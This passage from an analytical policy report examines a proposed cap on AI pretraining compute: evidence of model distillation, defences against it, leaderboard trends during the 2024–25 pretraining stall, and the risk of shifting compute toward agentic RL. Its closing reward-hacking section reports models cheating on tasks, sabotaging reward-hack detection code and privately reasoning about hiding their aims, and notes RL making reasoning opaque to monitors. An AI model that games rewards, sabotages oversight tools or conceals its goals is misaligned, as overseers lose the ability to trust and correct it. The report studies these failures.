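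They also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of compute or data. Past that amount, which is higher for larger students, pretraining on real text does at least as well. So if an incumbent published strong weights, entrants could use the probabilities to train a better model under a tight compute cap, but the benefit would fade under a generous one. The students were small and were measured by prediction error on English web text, so the result is weak evidence about how well a student learns to use software.

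The effect of copying is harder to judge on agent tasks, because much of the evidence comes from comparing finished products. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This pattern is equally consistent with developers copying the skills that are easiest to extract and with developers focusing their limited compute on skills that customers pay for.

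Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim for broad copying. The company says distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than rivals have collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic describes this research only in general terms and wants governments to act against distillation, so the claim needs an independent test.

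Both Anthropic and Gudibande's team could be right. A student model that learns from maths problems to break a task into steps and check its work can probably do the same in chemistry. But it won't know chemical facts that are in neither its base model nor the copied text. Copying should therefore narrow an incumbent's advantage in reasoning faster than its advantage in knowledge. Even so, the gains on tasks that weren't copied leave the student well short of the teacher.

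### What developers say has already happened

In early 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI claimed that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

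Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had ever measured.

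| Company accused by Anthropic | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot (February report) | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax (February report) | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | over 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

The token figures assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the three campaigns in the February report yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, which implies roughly the same rate. Alibaba's exchanges may have been shorter or longer.

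If Alibaba's total is anywhere near right, the 2023 experiment deserves less weight. Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset close to the size of a pretraining set, but they had only 150 million tokens. Alibaba would have had at least 10,000 times as many, or 1.5 trillion. By comparison, the larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run.

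DeepSeek's alleged campaign was far smaller, accounting for less than 1% of the three companies' exchanges. Its share comes to less than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS argues that an even split of the three companies' total would give each of them orders of magnitude more than that, but the split was far from even. These exchanges alone are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though some may have been more useful than their length suggests. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for RL.

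Outsiders can't check the counts, because Anthropic holds the account records. The company says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

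The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked the three companies named in February for comment, but its report includes no replies. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusations either. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to establish copying from a finished model. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI was also accusing Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry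 (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

An admission from an American company is better evidence that developers copy their competitors. Elon Musk was asked in a California court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He called it a general practice among AI companies and then answered "Partly", according to a report quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026). Mahmood testified to Congress that xAI has also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models.

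None of this measures how much the copying helped. CNAS explains that a direct test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. It instead argues that competitive, technically skilled companies would not keep spending money on copying if it didn't work. That is reasonable evidence that copying helps, but it doesn't show how close the student model gets to its teacher.

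### What defences cost

The simplest defence against copying is to hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, but this makes it harder for honest customers to diagnose its mistakes. Entrants can still train on the model's final answers.

A developer can also change what the teacher writes so that it teaches less. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) do this with a small stand-in for the unknown student:

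1. Before use, they work out which small change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at a chosen task, such as maths.
2. At each token, they run the stand-in with and without that change. The difference estimates how much harm a student would suffer from learning each candidate token.
3. They raise the probability of the harmful candidates slightly and let the teacher choose from the adjusted probabilities.

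The adjusted probability is proportional to:

(teacher's probability) × e^(λ × estimated harm)

The setting λ controls the strength of the defence, and the formula assumes ordinary sampling from the teacher's own probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their estimated harms are 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the second token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.52. Over thousands of tokens, such changes can spoil the text for training while most answers stay correct.

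The team tested this on school and competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. At one setting, students trained on the teacher's reasoning did worse than if they had not trained on it, while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. Making the teacher's choices more random harmed students as much only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

The defence still makes the teacher less accurate, which customers would notice on difficult work. It also takes two extra runs of the stand-in for every token. With a 3-billion-weight stand-in, this adds about 86% to the compute of a 7-billion-weight teacher but only 6% for a teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token. The experiments don't show whether so small a stand-in would protect against a student hundreds of times its size.

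Companies also look for customers whose requests look like attempts to collect training data. Anthropic has built automatic detectors, shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. The tighter checks also create obstacles for honest customers in those groups. Wider monitoring would conflict with privacy promises. Amazon's cloud service, for example, tells customers that it doesn't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the companies that made the models.

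Restricting release appears to work best at preventing distillation. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But this restriction also means it can't sell them to most of its customers.

Contract terms give a developer grounds to close an account or sue, which deters a company with assets in the same country more than a rival abroad. American officials have started to add government penalties. A House committee unanimously approved a bill on 22 April 2026 that would direct the government to identify and punish foreign copiers, and the White House promised help for American companies the next day. China has since warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

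These measures would affect some entrants more than others, even if all faced the same cap. An American start-up that respected its contracts could not copy a rival's model through its API without permission, while a developer beyond the reach of American courts might take the risk. Lawful copying could then limit the incumbents' advantage only if the incumbents agreed to license it.

### Would a cap count the teacher's compute?

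Busbridge and colleagues set out several ways to count the compute behind a distilled model, depending on whether the total includes the teacher's work for the student and the teacher's own pretraining. For example, suppose an entrant trains a 32-billion-weight student on a trillion tokens from a trillion-weight teacher whose pretraining took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Only some of these totals fit under a cap of 10^26 FLOP:

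| What the regulator counts | Total | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| Student's training and teacher's output | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Student's training and teacher's pretraining | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | No |
| All of these | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | No |

The EU's counting rules already include the compute used to train the original model when a developer distils it, and New York's legislature also covered some distilled models. If a cap used such a rule, no entrant could lawfully distil a grandfathered model whose training exceeded the cap. Incumbents would keep their large models but could not distil them into new small ones unless the exemption also covered those.

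A rule that counts the teacher's compute toward the entrant's cap would be hard to apply when the teacher is a rival's closed model. The entrant doesn't know how much compute went into the teacher, and the web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new base model learns from some of it. Regulators would need to set a minimum, such as a share of the training tokens that the teacher generated, below which the teacher doesn't count.

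A cap that didn't count the teacher model's training compute would be easier to evade, because developers could train other models on the outputs of an oversized model. But counting it would remove one of the few ways entrants could get close to incumbents. Regulators who want both to limit capabilities and to protect competition would have to trade some of one for the other.

### What incumbents lose by closing access

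An incumbent earns little from an entrant that copies its model through the API. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 400 billion tokens would bring in $20 million, and actual revenue would be lower because some of those tokens would be cheaper input. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS concludes that the harm from helping a competitor exceeds the revenue from copying campaigns. A cap on pretraining compute would increase that harm by making the incumbent's abilities scarcer.

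Closing the API to everyone would cost far more. At its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, Anthropic's revenue would total about $101 billion over 18 months. If tighter access drove away a tenth of those sales, the company would lose about $6.6 billion, assuming it keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is close to the entire scarcity value of a base model over the same period, which was $7.1 billion in the earlier example. The company would also lose those customers' feedback.

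Competition between incumbents makes closing API access even less attractive. If one incumbent withdraws its best model while another keeps selling an equally good one, the first loses customers and entrants can still copy the other model. A single owner of the strongest base model would be freer to restrict access, and a cap could leave one company in that position for some time.

Copying could stop a lead from growing without closing it. Suppose an incumbent's product improves by 20 points a year through RL, and an entrant copies every gain six months later but makes none of its own. The entrant would stay 10 points behind, plus any base-model gap it couldn't copy. If it could copy only 70% of each gain, its deficit would grow by 6 points a year. The delay might be shorter than six months. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax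 redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

An entrant can't copy a model that the incumbent uses only internally. Under a cap, an incumbent could sell access to an older or weaker version and keep its strongest model for its own research. Copying would then limit the incumbent's lead in products but leave most of its lead in research.

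## What happened when pretraining stalled in 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI's base models hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025. Most leading developers put their extra training compute into reinforcement learning (RL) rather than larger pretraining runs. No law required this, but the period is the closest thing so far to a test of a pretraining-only cap, because products kept improving while pretraining slowed.

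Products improved quickly while pretraining stalled, but the leader's margin did not keep growing. It jumped when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, then shrank again within a year. Two newcomers, DeepSeek and xAI, came within three points of the top on a scale where the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. The quick improvement fits the view that incumbents would pull ahead under a cap on pretraining compute, but that view also implies that the owners of the strongest base models would gain most from the new methods and that newcomers would fall further behind.

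### How far did pretraining slow down?

That scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer. It scored 137.6, higher than any earlier model without reasoning training. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.7 in January.

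GPT-5 followed in August, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal mainly to cost. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch's illustrative figures, a model like GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. Epoch estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

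OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch thinks this would have taken too long, because RL on a larger model needs more compute for each experiment and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

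Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and test new methods.

The slowdown extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a leading model would have used about 56 times as much as GPT-4. Some companies trained larger models, including Meta with Llama 4 Behemoth, but those models didn't clearly beat the best competing models.

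### OpenAI's loss figures

The figures OpenAI published in November 2026 give a more direct view of its base models, covering 13 models tested on the same held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

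Even the slow line may overstate progress during the stall, because it starts with GPT-3.5. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from about 0.99 to 0.91, is about as large as the fitted line's total drop before February 2026, which leaves little room for improvement after GPT-4. thezvi also reads the graph as showing little difference between the bases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, and he dates the recovery to GPT-5.3.

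One reason to be careful with this graph is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the figures for this. If the newer tokens are 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a newer model that scored 0.91 would be about 5% better than GPT-4. An uncorrected change could hide some progress around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but it would not explain why the figures stayed flat from then until GPT-5.2, or why they fell so quickly in 2026.

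The test set is also small, and it is all code, so a developer that puts more code into pretraining could lower its score without making the model much better at anything else. Toby Ord, who has argued that RL is an inefficient use of compute, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible.

There is evidence for a stall besides the graph. More than a year before OpenAI published its figures, Epoch had estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The size of the 2026 acceleration is less certain because it is based on a handful of models and one test.

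### How much did products improve?

GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. This gain of about 27 points is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, yet the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. thezvi reports that the base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher.

Progress sped up during the stall. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year. The best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a single series to all models and finds a speedup of 90% starting in April 2024. The first reasoning model came five months later, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning training contributed.

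Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it tested, including the length of tasks AI agents can complete and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seemed to be the main cause.

These results strongly support one premise of the argument for incumbent advantage, that a company can greatly improve its products without a better base model, but they don't show which companies will get that improvement.

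### Did the leaders pull away?

The distances below show how many points each developer's best released model was behind the leader's in Epoch's scores at a given date.

| Date | Leader | Second-placed developer | Fifth-placed developer | Best Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI, 126.2 | 5.1 behind | 9.3 behind | 9.2 behind |
| 1 September 2024 | Anthropic, 130.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
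| End of 2024 | OpenAI, 142.7 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, 155.1 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

By September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Google were within three points of one another. OpenAI had made little progress in pretraining after GPT-4, and the others had caught up.

RL then spread the field out again, and four months later fifth place was almost 12 points behind. An incumbent that expected to benefit from a cap could cite those months, because OpenAI opened a large lead without a much better base model. But by the end of 2025, second place was only two points behind. Epoch's margins of error are often two or three points either way, so the small gaps in the table don't establish which company was ahead.

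A point also represents less time when the field is moving faster. At 6 points a year, the 2.8-point gap between first and fifth place in September 2024 equaled nearly six months of progress. At 14 points a year, the 11.6-point gap at the end of 2024 equaled ten months, and the 6.1-point gap in August 2026 equaled about five. Measured in time, the field was about as close together in August 2026 as it had been before reasoning models.

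The time that rivals needed to match a leading model gives the same impression:

| Leading model | Time until another developer matched its score | Time until a Chinese developer did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 18 months (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| o1 (December 2024) | 3 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 months (a Qwen3 reasoning model) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 months (GLM-5.1) |
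| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7 months (Kimi K3) |

Models with published weights also caught up faster. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 16 months to match GPT-4, while one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models took seven months to match o1.

OpenAI held the top score from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two periods totaling 39 days, when Google held it. This fits the weaker prediction that an incumbent can stay ahead while base models aren't improving, but not the prediction that its lead keeps growing.

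Users didn't always agree with the index either. According to Second Thoughts, insiders nearly all agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding. But Anthropic was third on Epoch's index at the end of 2025, five points behind OpenAI.

### DeepSeek, xAI and Meta

The two newcomers came closer than the year-end figures show. DeepSeek's R1 was 3.0 points behind o1 at its release in January 2025. xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro, the leading model at the time, at its release in July.

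Neither company kept its position, and by the end of 2025 DeepSeek was 8.6 points behind and xAI 8.2. DeepSeek kept building on its V3 base for the rest of that year and gained 6.8 points after R1. OpenAI gained 12.4 points in about a year, from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and its o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. This difference in gains is probably the best evidence from the period for a widening lead, but OpenAI's larger RL budget may well have been the cause, because DeepSeek's base doesn't seem to have been weaker. Without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.4.

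Meta's record is harder to reconcile with the idea that a strong base model gives its owner a lasting advantage. In September 2024, Meta was one point behind the leader. By the end of 2025 it was 22 points behind, although it had trained one of the largest models in the industry. Second Thoughts attributes the decline to dysfunction and changes of leadership. In April 2026, Muse Spark, the successor to Meta's Llama models, came within six points of the leader.

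Google had far more money, chips and data than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Second Thoughts judged in spring 2026 that Google couldn't keep pace with them. Some Google DeepMind engineers preferred to program with Claude. Talent, focus and early success seem to have mattered at least as much as the resources that a cap would affect.

### Who gained most from reasoning training?

The stronger claim about incumbents holds only if post-training adds more to a stronger base model than to a weaker one. The first reasoning models allow a crude comparison. The starting scores below are for each company's best model without reasoning training at the end of 2024.

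| Developer | Starting model | Early reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 129.4 | o1, 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3, 133.1 | R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

OpenAI started lowest and gained the most. This doesn't show that weak bases respond better to RL, because the companies used different amounts of compute and different methods, and apart from DeepSeek's pair, the two models in each row may not share a base. Google's model was also an early first attempt, and the company reached 144.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro two months later. The comparison still suggests that skill at RL and an early start could outweigh a base-model gap of several points.

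The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, that the acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. In this account, Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but its rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up. Epoch's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 23 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.

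nostalgebraist suspects that both companies went through the same change, the move to large-scale RL, about a year apart. If so, RL gave OpenAI a head start that another well-funded company could later make up.

METR explains Anthropic's change differently. It investigated the company and concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). This explanation is more worrying for entrants because rivals can't easily obtain an AI research assistant that its owner keeps for internal use, whereas they can learn a training method.

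### What changed when pretraining resumed?

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its log-perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) outlines a likely sequence of events. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, a new base model from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model for GPT-6.2 probably followed five or six months later, which left enough time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw considers this the leading explanation and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

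Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, the leader's advantage over both fifth place and the best Chinese developer narrowed. Third place stayed about five points behind the leader, which left OpenAI and Anthropic some distance ahead of the rest. If better bases were what separated the leaders from everyone else, the field should have spread out instead.

The best public score didn't start rising faster either. Epoch's straight line, which rises 14 points a year, fits the leading models from September 2024 to June 2026, with no obvious bend in February, when OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall seven times as fast. Perhaps better base models made up for shrinking gains from RL. It may also take companies many months to turn a better base model into a better product, or the real change may be smaller than the loss figures suggest.

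Scores through August are too early to settle the question, though. Epoch collected them on 1 September, and they include no GPT-6 model, so they miss the part of the year when OpenAI's base models improved most. They also leave out models that companies use only internally. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that its internal models rule this out. The leaders may therefore be further ahead in their own research than the public scores suggest.

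gw's account also has an implication for the end of a cap. OpenAI went on improving its pretraining methods during the stall and applied them together once it had the chips. After a cap of several years, any company with enough chips could do the same, and the largest jump would probably go to whichever had the best unpublished methods.

### How would a legal cap differ?

During the stall, entrants such as DeepSeek and xAI could still pretrain whatever models they could afford. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and that most estimates put its compute closer to 10^26 FLOP than 10^27. A cap at 10^26 FLOP might have prohibited that run, but would almost certainly have allowed DeepSeek's, which reportedly cost less than $6 million.

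The period therefore resembles a cap that entrants can train up to, either because the incumbents' models are below it or because it limits how low prediction error can go and no existing model is past it. The convergence before September 2024 is a reasonable guide to what would happen to base models under such a cap, but a poor one if the cap were set below what the incumbents already own. The period did not test the premise that entrants cannot build, buy or copy an equal base, because all three were possible. Strong open weights were available, and American developers accuse several Chinese companies of copying their models through APIs.

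DeepSeek also published its method for training R1, which made it easier for others to follow OpenAI into reasoning models. If companies under a cap treated RL as their main remaining advantage, they might publish less, and a head start like OpenAI's could last longer than it did in 2025.

Whether RL adds more to stronger base models is still almost untested, because outsiders don't know how strong most companies' base models were. Only OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable figures, and Microsoft trained its model after the stall.

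The stall also came when post-training had unusual room to grow. Developers were using about 1% as much compute for it as for pretraining. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase it tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would mean doubling the whole training budget. In September 2025, Epoch expected that such growth couldn't last much more than another year. A company that entered a cap today would already have a large RL budget, so it would have trouble repeating OpenAI's 27-point gain on a base model that hardly improved.

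## Would the cap steer companies toward training agents by reinforcement learning?

A company barred from pretraining a larger base model could move its chips, money and staff to work the cap doesn't cover. An obvious choice is reinforcement learning (RL) on long tasks, which developers use to turn a language model into an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal with little supervision. A cap meant to slow AI down could therefore encourage the kind of AI that most worries many of the cap's supporters. This effect is probably real but modest, because companies raised their RL budgets tenfold or more with no cap in force.

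### Substitutes and complements

If a city limits the land available for offices, developers build taller, because extra storeys can replace land. Economists call land and storeys substitutes. Cars and tyres are complements, because a tyre is no use without a car, so limiting the number of cars reduces tyre sales.

Pretraining and RL are partly substitutes and partly complements. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training methods behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch calls the factor rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. The saving also came from inventing a better method, so it is a poor guide to what a company would gain by doubling its spending on a method it already uses.

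Some of the evidence that pretraining and RL are complements comes from Cursor, whose better-pretrained models did better after the same RL. Cursor says the ultimate purpose of its continued pretraining is to improve RL, and it chose Kimi K2.5 partly by measuring how well candidate base models predicted Cursor's own code.

Under a cap, a company's decision to spend more on RL would depend on the return on the next dollar. Suppose another $100 million of RL would earn $160 million on the larger base model a company had planned to build, $130 million on the one it has now, and $80 million on a much weaker one. An incumbent would still spend the money, though it would have had more reason to with the larger model, while an entrant with the weak model would not. The complementarity between RL and base model strength therefore wouldn't stop incumbents from shifting to RL, but it could keep entrants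 from joining them.

A cap would also give incumbents longer to recover what they spend on RL. Suppose an RL run costs $300 million and adds $50 million a month to profit. If the company moves to a new base model after five months, the run earns only $250 million. If a cap keeps the old base in service for 18 months, it earns $900 million. The real difference would be smaller, because practice problems and checkers carry over to a new base, and rivals' improvements would reduce the extra profit.

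### How developers divide their compute

Leading companies don't publish how they split research compute between pretraining and RL. The closest public figures separate final training runs, including post-training, from all other research. The estimates below come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, draw on the companies' stock market filings.

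| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If these shares still hold, a cap that stopped every large pretraining run would directly free less than a quarter of research compute. It would free more as companies no longer needed the experiments that prepare for such runs.

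Companies can move chips between uses fairly easily. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. The site estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL only 5 to 20%, and their appendix gives an even lower range for RL. On those assumptions, a dollar moved from pretraining to RL buys perhaps half as many operations, or fewer.

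Companies might use the chips freed by the cap to serve customers instead of for RL. Anthropic has had more customer demand than it could meet, and meeting it might be more profitable than another RL run.

RL budgets have grown very quickly even without a cap, as OpenAI's did between o1 and o3. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes an RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute of earlier runs. xAI also expanded its training problems beyond mainly maths and code to many other subjects, and trained the model to use tools. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times as much RL for its coding agent as for the previous version, on the same base model. Post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

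These are product announcements, and none gives a total in FLOP, but they show the same trend. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis also reports it, attributing 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. It adds that OpenAI had pretraining problems during that time. Some of OpenAI's RL spending may therefore have been a substitute for pretraining, as it would be under a cap, although the obstacle was technical rather than legal.

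Cursor's next step suggests that RL can't fully replace pretraining. After several rounds of RL on other companies' base models, Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A cap might forbid that model, and Cursor would then have to choose between doing more RL on an old base model and spending less.

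Anthropic's delayed pretraining run gives a little evidence of how a company reassigns staff it no longer needs for pretraining. Mynavi News reports that the technical staff Anthropic moved to safety and related work came mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, so RL lost staff too. But Anthropic chose to slow down, and a company that obeyed a cap reluctantly would have more reason to move its pretraining staff to RL.

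### Why it matters which kind of training grows

Some people who want to slow AI would accept systems that answer questions on request, which they consider tools, but not systems that pursue goals by themselves. Pretraining produces something closer to a tool, because it rewards only accurate prediction, and the model's output at this stage has no effect outside the training computer. The resulting model can imitate people who scheme, because the training text contains them, but pretraining has not rewarded it for succeeding at a scheme.

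In RL on long tasks, the model runs programs, reads the results and tries again, and the checker often tests only the final state. If an attempt passes after 300 steps, training makes all 300 more likely, even if one of them broke a rule. Cursor describes a similar problem. When its agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist and then made hundreds of valid requests, the mistake hardly affected the final reward.

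RL on short maths problems carries less of this risk, since the model has few ways to act. But customers pay for completed work, so companies have a reason to put extra RL compute into long tasks.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In some of these tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rewrite it. The model sometimes recovered the missing information instead, in one case from a leftover cache file and in another by decompiling code. Cursor found these cases with automated monitors and concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning requires increasing care.

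Recovering a deleted function is fairly harmless by itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether such habits spread. The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then ran RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning described hiding its real aims.

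Conventional safety training improved the model's behaviour in ordinary chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Instructions during RL that said cheating was acceptable in this setting were a simpler and more effective remedy. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour, but weaker evidence of how often it does in normal training, because the researchers had taught the model about cheating and picked tasks that allowed it.

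RL can also make a model's reasoning harder to read, which matters because many monitors work by reading it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model and rewarded correct answers whatever the reasoning looked like. Its reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A company under pressure to get more from RL might leave out such a reward.

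### Incidents with long-running agents

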